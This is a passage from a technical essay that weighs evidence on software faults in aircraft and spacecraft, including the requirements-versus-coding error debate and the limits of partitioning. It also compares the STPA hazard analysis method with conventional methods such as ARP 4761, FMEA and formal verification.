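| A requirement was wrong | The autopilot and flight controls took too long to hand over, which emerged in a test with one engine out on a sloping runway |
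| The requirement was right, but the code was wrong | A program used a counter without first giving it a starting value |
| A requirement was missing | A restarted unit used a sensor that had failed years earlier |
| A requirement covered only normal operation | A long power interruption set off false warnings of a leak |
| Two systems had conflicting requirements | One system changes how it votes among readings, which causes problems for a system connected to it |
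| A failure spread through several systems | A generator fails, and the pilots lose displays or face confusing alerts |
| Designers did not foresee what pilots would do | Pilots of two MD-11s moved the controls with the autopilot on, and the airplanes lurched |
| A change to one system upset another | A team misses a subtle effect of another team's change |

The third scenario happened to a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005. One of the accelerometers in its air data unit had failed in 2001, and the software had correctly ignored it. But each time the airplane's power went off and on, the restart hid the failure. When a second accelerometer failed as the airplane climbed out of Perth, the software went back to using the first one, and the unit passed false data to the autopilot and the flight computer through their normal connections. The nose pitched up, the airplane climbed from 36,000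 to 41,000 feet, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots returned safely to Perth.

DeSalvo and Fogarty identified four root causes:

- incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements
- incorrect implementation of correct requirements
- inadequate analysis of how a change affects other systems
- poor planning

The third cause is also a fair description of what went wrong when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in the same year.

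Only one of the eight scenarios was a simple coding error, but this proportion means very little because the FAA had asked for a study of requirements problems and the researchers looked for those. They started with seven accidents and incidents and kept only the 777 case, rejecting the others for reasons such as data being hard to obtain or the lessons being hard to apply to digital systems. They also reviewed 46 FAA directives about software on Boeing aircraft and kept three for further analysis.

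DeSalvo and Fogarty acknowledged that working backwards from accidents misses some requirements problems. They therefore sent a questionnaire to ten Boeing experts, each with more than 20 years in aviation. Their questions were about where and why the requirements process was breaking down, so the answers could not show how common requirements errors are compared with coding errors.

### One fault, several possible categories

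Many faults fit more than one category, so the totals depend on who classifies them. DeSalvo and Fogarty listed the 777's fault as a missing requirement because nobody had specified what the unit should reset when it powered up in flight. They also called it a "latent software error". An investigator who believed any competent programmer would have preserved the record of a failed sensor could reasonably classify it as a coding error.

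Prokop's list has similar difficulties. It classifies Ariane 501 as a programming mistake, although the missing trajectory data in its specification was a requirements problem. It places Mars Polar Lander under sensor input and Mars Climate Orbiter under data, although the latter was lost because of a mismatch between metric and imperial units, which is a typical interface error.

Prokop describes several of the judgements as subjective. The most subjective category is "unknown-unknowns", for problems that a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort. It contains 16% of the incidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Placing those crashes there is hard to reconcile with the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which concluded that FAA specialists would probably have asked for a further study if they had known the details of MCAS.

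It would be unfair to count every missing requirement as a mistake by whoever wrote the first version. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, looked at seven spacecraft whose software requirements changed after launch because of problems in flight. The original requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes added requirements to handle rare events or to make up for hardware that had failed or proved inadequate.

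The fault that made an A320 pitch down in October 2025 would be just as hard to classify. If a software update had made the computer more vulnerable to radiation, and radiation then changed a stored value, the fault could count as a hardware fault, a design fault or a missing requirement.

### Faults that testing has already removed

Aviation and space agencies spend heavily on checking code, which changes the mix of remaining faults. Suppose developers make 700 coding errors and 300 requirements errors, and that code reviews and tests remove 99% of the coding errors while requirements reviews remove 80% of the requirements errors. That leaves 7 coding errors and 60 requirements errors, so about 90% of the faults in service come from requirements.

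DeSalvo and Fogarty drew a similar conclusion from their own material. They wrote that software generally does "exactly what it was designed to do", and took this as evidence that DO-178, the standard for airborne software, is broadly adequate. A critic could use the same observation to argue that people in aviation focus too much on code. Both views could be right, because the standard may be very good at removing coding errors but do little about wrong requirements.

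Isolation can distort the figures in the same way. A fleet of partitioned computers might have 1,000 dangerous faults, half of which would interfere with another component's memory or processor time and half of which would send wrong data or commands through permitted channels. If partitioning contains 98% of the first group and none of the second, 510 faults cause incidents, and only 10 of those incidents (2%) involve interference. Without partitions, the number of incidents would almost double, but someone who saw only the incident reports might conclude that interference is too rare to worry about.

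The same 2% could come from a fleet with no partitions, in which only 10 of 510 faults would have caused interference. Partitions would be nearly useless in that fleet. To tell the two fleets apart, engineers would need either records of the faults that partitions stopped, such as refused memory accesses and programs that overran their allotted time, or a comparison of similar systems with and without partitions. None of these studies includes such data.

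### Whether isolation would have helped

A fault's origin in the requirements or the code also does not determine whether isolation can contain it. Ariane 501's overflow came partly from a gap in the specification, but running the unneeded calculation in its own partition might have saved the rocket. Partitioning would not have helped in Boeing's second scenario, where a coding error made a system shut itself down when its counter reached a certain value. The error did not damage any other program.

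Prokop's one-line summaries are rough evidence, but few of them clearly describe one program disrupting another through shared memory or processor time. The clearest case is Mars Pathfinder in 1997, where an urgent task had to wait for a less urgent one that was holding something both needed, a fault called *priority inversion*. Most of the other summaries involve wrong calculations, wrong data, bad commands or situations nobody had planned for.

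This is better evidence for the critics than the share of requirements errors. Many of the spacecraft flew before partitioned computers were common, so partitioning cannot be the main reason interference appears so rarely. But their designers may have isolated functions in other ways, for example by giving them separate computers, or kept the programs small enough to check thoroughly. Short summaries can also hide interference, especially in cases like Toyota's, where a restart erased the evidence.

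The list is also weak evidence about airliners, because spacecraft make up 56% of it and aircraft only 15%, or eight incidents. The only airliners carrying passengers or flying for an airline were the Qantas A330, the Tu-204 that overran the runway in Moscow and the 737 MAX. In all four of their accidents (the 737 MAX crashed twice), software responded badly to its inputs, and partitioning would not have prevented any of them.

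The evidence shows that a less assured component can do harm without corrupting another. It does not show that isolation is of little use, because nobody has counted the accidents that isolation prevented. The evidence is more useful for deciding what to improve next in systems that already have good partitions and well-tested code. In the hypothetical partitioned fleet, raising containment from 98% to 99% would prevent five more incidents, while halving the number of faults that pass through permitted channels would prevent 250.

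## Comparisons of systems-theoretic and conventional hazard analysis

Engineers must find the faults that pass through permitted channels before they can remove them. STPA looks for unsafe commands as well as failures. Adding it to a conventional analysis often turns up hazards that the first analysis missed, but it is much less clear that STPA finds more than another good method would with the same effort. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Leveson and Thomas, who report that STPA has found more causes of accidents than older methods in every comparison.

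Many of the comparisons come from supporters of STPA. Leveson (2003) judged an STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree analysis. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) noted in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that earlier comparisons came from people who had introduced STPA or helped develop it. Their involvement is a reason to check who did each analysis, what the analysts already knew about the system's flaws, and how much time they spent, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

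### The wheel brake example

The original edition of ARP 4761, the aviation standard for safety assessment, contains a worked example about an airliner's wheel brakes. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues analysed the same brakes with STPA. *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) lists the main differences between the two results.

| | ARP 4761 | STPA |
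|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Mostly probability limits, plus some design rules to support the assumption that failures are independent | Rules for how the brakes must behave, including when nothing has failed |
| Protection | Mainly spare components and monitors | Any safe design feature, including removing the hazard altogether |
| Pilots | Outside the system, mainly as a safeguard against failures | Part of the system, and a possible source of hazards |
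| Software | Left out of the probability calculations and covered by the DO-178 standard | Analysed like any other component |

Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* gives the example of a conventional requirement that the chance of all the wheels braking unintentionally during take-off, once the airplane is moving too fast to stop safely, must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. For a five-hour flight, this equals the usual limit for a catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The requirement is a reasonable target for the whole system, but a programmer cannot turn it into code.

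Fabre (2014) opened a mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, by quoting the MIT group's conclusion. The group wrote that the conventional process had omitted hazards, "particularly those associated with software, human factors and operations". Hypothetical hazards of these three types might look like this:

- The automatic brakes release too early because the anti-skid system makes the wheel speeds pulse, and the software concludes that the airplane has already slowed down.
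- The pilots do not press the pedals because they think the automatic brakes are armed, but the brakes have disarmed themselves without a clear warning.
- An airline flies with one brake disabled, as its rules allow, but the software still assumes that all the brakes work.

Nothing has to break unexpectedly in any of these cases. An analysis that starts from failures could therefore overlook them.

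The MIT group considered the software verification in DO-178C still necessary and described STPA as one possible improvement among others. It did not propose replacing the whole conventional process.

### Replies to the comparison

Squair (2014) replied in the same discussion that the group had compared STPA only with the standard's own example, in which other researchers had found problems as early as 1999. Squair thought the example did not serve the standard particularly well. This is a good objection because an example in a standard has to be short enough to teach the method, and a team certifying a real airplane would probably do a fuller analysis. But Squair also called the MIT report "spot on" about how heavily ARP 4761 concentrates on failures.

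Ladkin (2014), another participant, regarded redoing a worked example as a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from the result. He agreed that traditional methods miss important hazards, and cited the Malaysia Airlines 777 that pitched up near Perth and the false angle-of-attack data on the Qantas A330. However, he thought engineers could do much better with modest improvements to the methods they already use, such as a reliable check of whether a fault tree is complete.

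Ladkin also said that people often respond to such comparisons by arguing that any PhD student can improve a method until it does better on a chosen example. Several people had done this with the pressure tank example in a well-known fault tree handbook. Ladkin's group produced a tree that he considered more complete than both the handbook's and Leveson's.

STPA can also miss problems that another method finds. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used the formal modelling language Alloy to analyse an example from one of Leveson's books and found problems that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then found further problems that Jackson seemed to have missed. Later analysts can build on earlier work, so a longer list of hazards does not by itself show that the last method used is better.

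Abrecht and colleagues, including Leveson, answered part of Squair's objection by studying a real aircraft. They applied STPA to part of the warning system of an army helicopter, the UH-60MU, and compared the results with an independent conventional analysis. With STPA, they found the same causes of hazards, plus design flaws, human behaviour and interactions that the conventional analysis had not covered. This is better evidence than the wheel brake example, but no second team repeated the conventional analysis, so some of the additional findings may have come from examining the system a second time rather than from STPA.

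### Checking the brakes with formal methods

*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* reports a design flaw that Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues from Boeing and the Italian institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler found without using STPA. They studied a more detailed wheel brake example from AIR6110, a document that shows engineers how to apply ARP4754A and ARP 4761 together.

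AIR6110 develops the brakes in four versions:

1. The first has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit.
2. The second has two circuits and two control units, so that the brakes can survive more failures.
3. The third replaces the two control units with a single unit that has two channels, which is cheaper and easier to maintain.
4. The fourth corrects a flaw in the third, which did not reliably keep the different braking modes from operating at the same time.

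Bozzano and colleagues built a formal model of each version. They specified what each component could assume about its surroundings and what it had to guarantee, then used software to check whether these assumptions and guarantees together implied the requirements for the whole system. They then added possible failures to the models, and the software generated fault trees.

The flaw affected more versions than AIR6110 had reported, and engineers could have detected it in the second version. It involved how the control units and hydraulics worked together, the kind of problem that critics say conventional analysis tends to miss. The formal analysis found it while still using fault trees and probabilities.

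The models were greatly simplified. Hydraulic pressure could take only whole values from 0 to 10, and a wheel was either rolling or stopped. The study also concentrated on five safety requirements, which covered loss of braking and unintended braking but not late braking, as in the Warsaw accident. The software could have checked for late braking only if someone had thought to write a requirement for it.

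STPA can help engineers find such missing requirements, and formal methods can check a design against them, so the two approaches are less like rivals than the comparisons suggest. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a report for the FAA co-authored by Leveson, suggests adding a step to STPA in which engineers systematically refine the design.

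### A comparison with roughly equal effort

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. In FMEA, engineers list how each part of a system could fail and work out the effects. They may also score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. A software defect that prevented the switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker imitating a sensor was just as severe, but scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because it seemed unlikely.

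One researcher had already applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, applied FMEA using the same documents but without reviewing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time.

| | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Found with FMEA | 21 |
| Found with STPA | 22 |
| Found with both | 13 |
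| Distinct hazards in total | 30 |

The two methods identified similar numbers of hazards, and the researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results. However, each method missed eight or nine hazards that the other found, so using both identified over a third more hazards than using either alone.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. If the two methods' chances of finding a hazard were independent, the expected total would be 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36, including about six that neither method found. The true number is probably higher because analysts, like programmers, tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

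This study controlled effort and prior knowledge better than the wheel brake comparison did, but only one person applied each method, and the results might have differed if they had swapped. The FMEA explicitly covered software defects and missing services between components, so it was broader than the hardware analysis that critics of FMEA usually have in mind. The system description came from patents and published papers, and there was no accident record to show which of the 30 hazards mattered most.

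### The Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) is the largest recent evaluation. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors, so neither was a neutral judge of the method.

About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, and the International Civil Aviation Organization took part. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. Afterwards they compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither they nor the original teams had known about.

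The participants found safety-critical flaws that the original teams had missed. In the final survey, all respondents said that STPA offered value beyond current practice and was better at identifying assumptions about people and automation. More than two-thirds agreed on every question. About 70 other FAA employees had given similar answers after earlier classes.

Most participants also believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. They already knew how MCAS had contributed to the crashes and had discussed the accidents at length, though those who missed part of the discussion could still answer the question. Their opinion is informed, but it is weak evidence of what they would have found before the first crash.

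One participant suggested that STPA could also reduce costs. In the participant's view, a system built mostly to level C, with level A monitors and an extensive STPA review, might be safer than one in which every flight-critical component meets level A. This challenges the usual way of assigning assurance levels, but the evaluation did not test it.

Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not apply STPA to a full certification, that the participants did not speak for their agencies, and that people could skip questions. The report also doesn't state how many flaws each participant found or missed, or how many hours they worked. Without those figures, readers can't compare how much effort each method takes to find a hazard.

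### Tests in which the analysts did not know the answer

Participants learned about the real problems only after finding flaws in their own projects, so hindsight cannot explain those findings. But the test still favoured STPA, because problems that emerge after certification are usually ones that the conventional process missed or underestimated. If the conventional process had caught a flaw that STPA would miss, the designers would probably have corrected it before the system entered service, so the test would not have included it.

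Thomas and Van Houdt describe a better test from 2020, in which separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to a cooling system. None knew that the real design had later been involved in serious incidents. Only the STPA team identified the critical flaws behind those incidents, including unsafe automation and wrong assumptions about the operators. Every team did a new analysis, so a second look cannot explain the result. The choice of incidents may still have favoured STPA, and the test covered only one system, in a study by Thomas.

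An STPA study published in 2014 examined an engine control system that engineers had already approved and flown for two years. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the study found a single cause that could defeat several supposedly independent parts, as well as 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. The designers made several late changes. Similar systems approved without STPA later shut down both engines twice, for reasons the study had identified years earlier. This is good evidence that STPA can identify a real interaction hazard in advance, though it would be stronger with a count of how many of the study's other warnings proved relevant.

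The measure of success can also favour one method. In a 2017 study, separate teams applied STPA and functional hazard assessment, a conventional method, to an unmanned aircraft that automatically avoids other aircraft. The conventional method did not cover five of the nine types of unsafe coordination, and those five types accounted for about 45% of the known dangerous scenarios. It also missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four types, so it missed about three-quarters of the known scenarios (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75). But the known scenarios were apparently those that STPA had found, in which case STPA could not have missed any.

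A team at the helicopter maker Bell had planned to add its STPA findings to its conventional analysis, but in 2022 it found a more basic problem. Standard methods such as functional hazard assessment could not represent some of the unsafe behaviour, even after the team knew about it. Analyst carelessness cannot explain this limitation. Bell still used STPA alongside the standard process rather than instead of it.

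STPA results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt write that teams typically need an experienced facilitator and have limited success without one. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) proposed a more formal way to develop accident scenarios, partly to make results less dependent on the analyst. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) still lists as goals of the procedure finding gaps and helping new users who get stuck.

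FAA staff have recommended applying STPA to a real project next, with an expert facilitator and a team drawn from the agency and industry. A second team could analyse the same design with conventional methods for the same number of hours. This would cost more, but it would help separate the benefit of STPA from the benefit of having capable people examine the design again.
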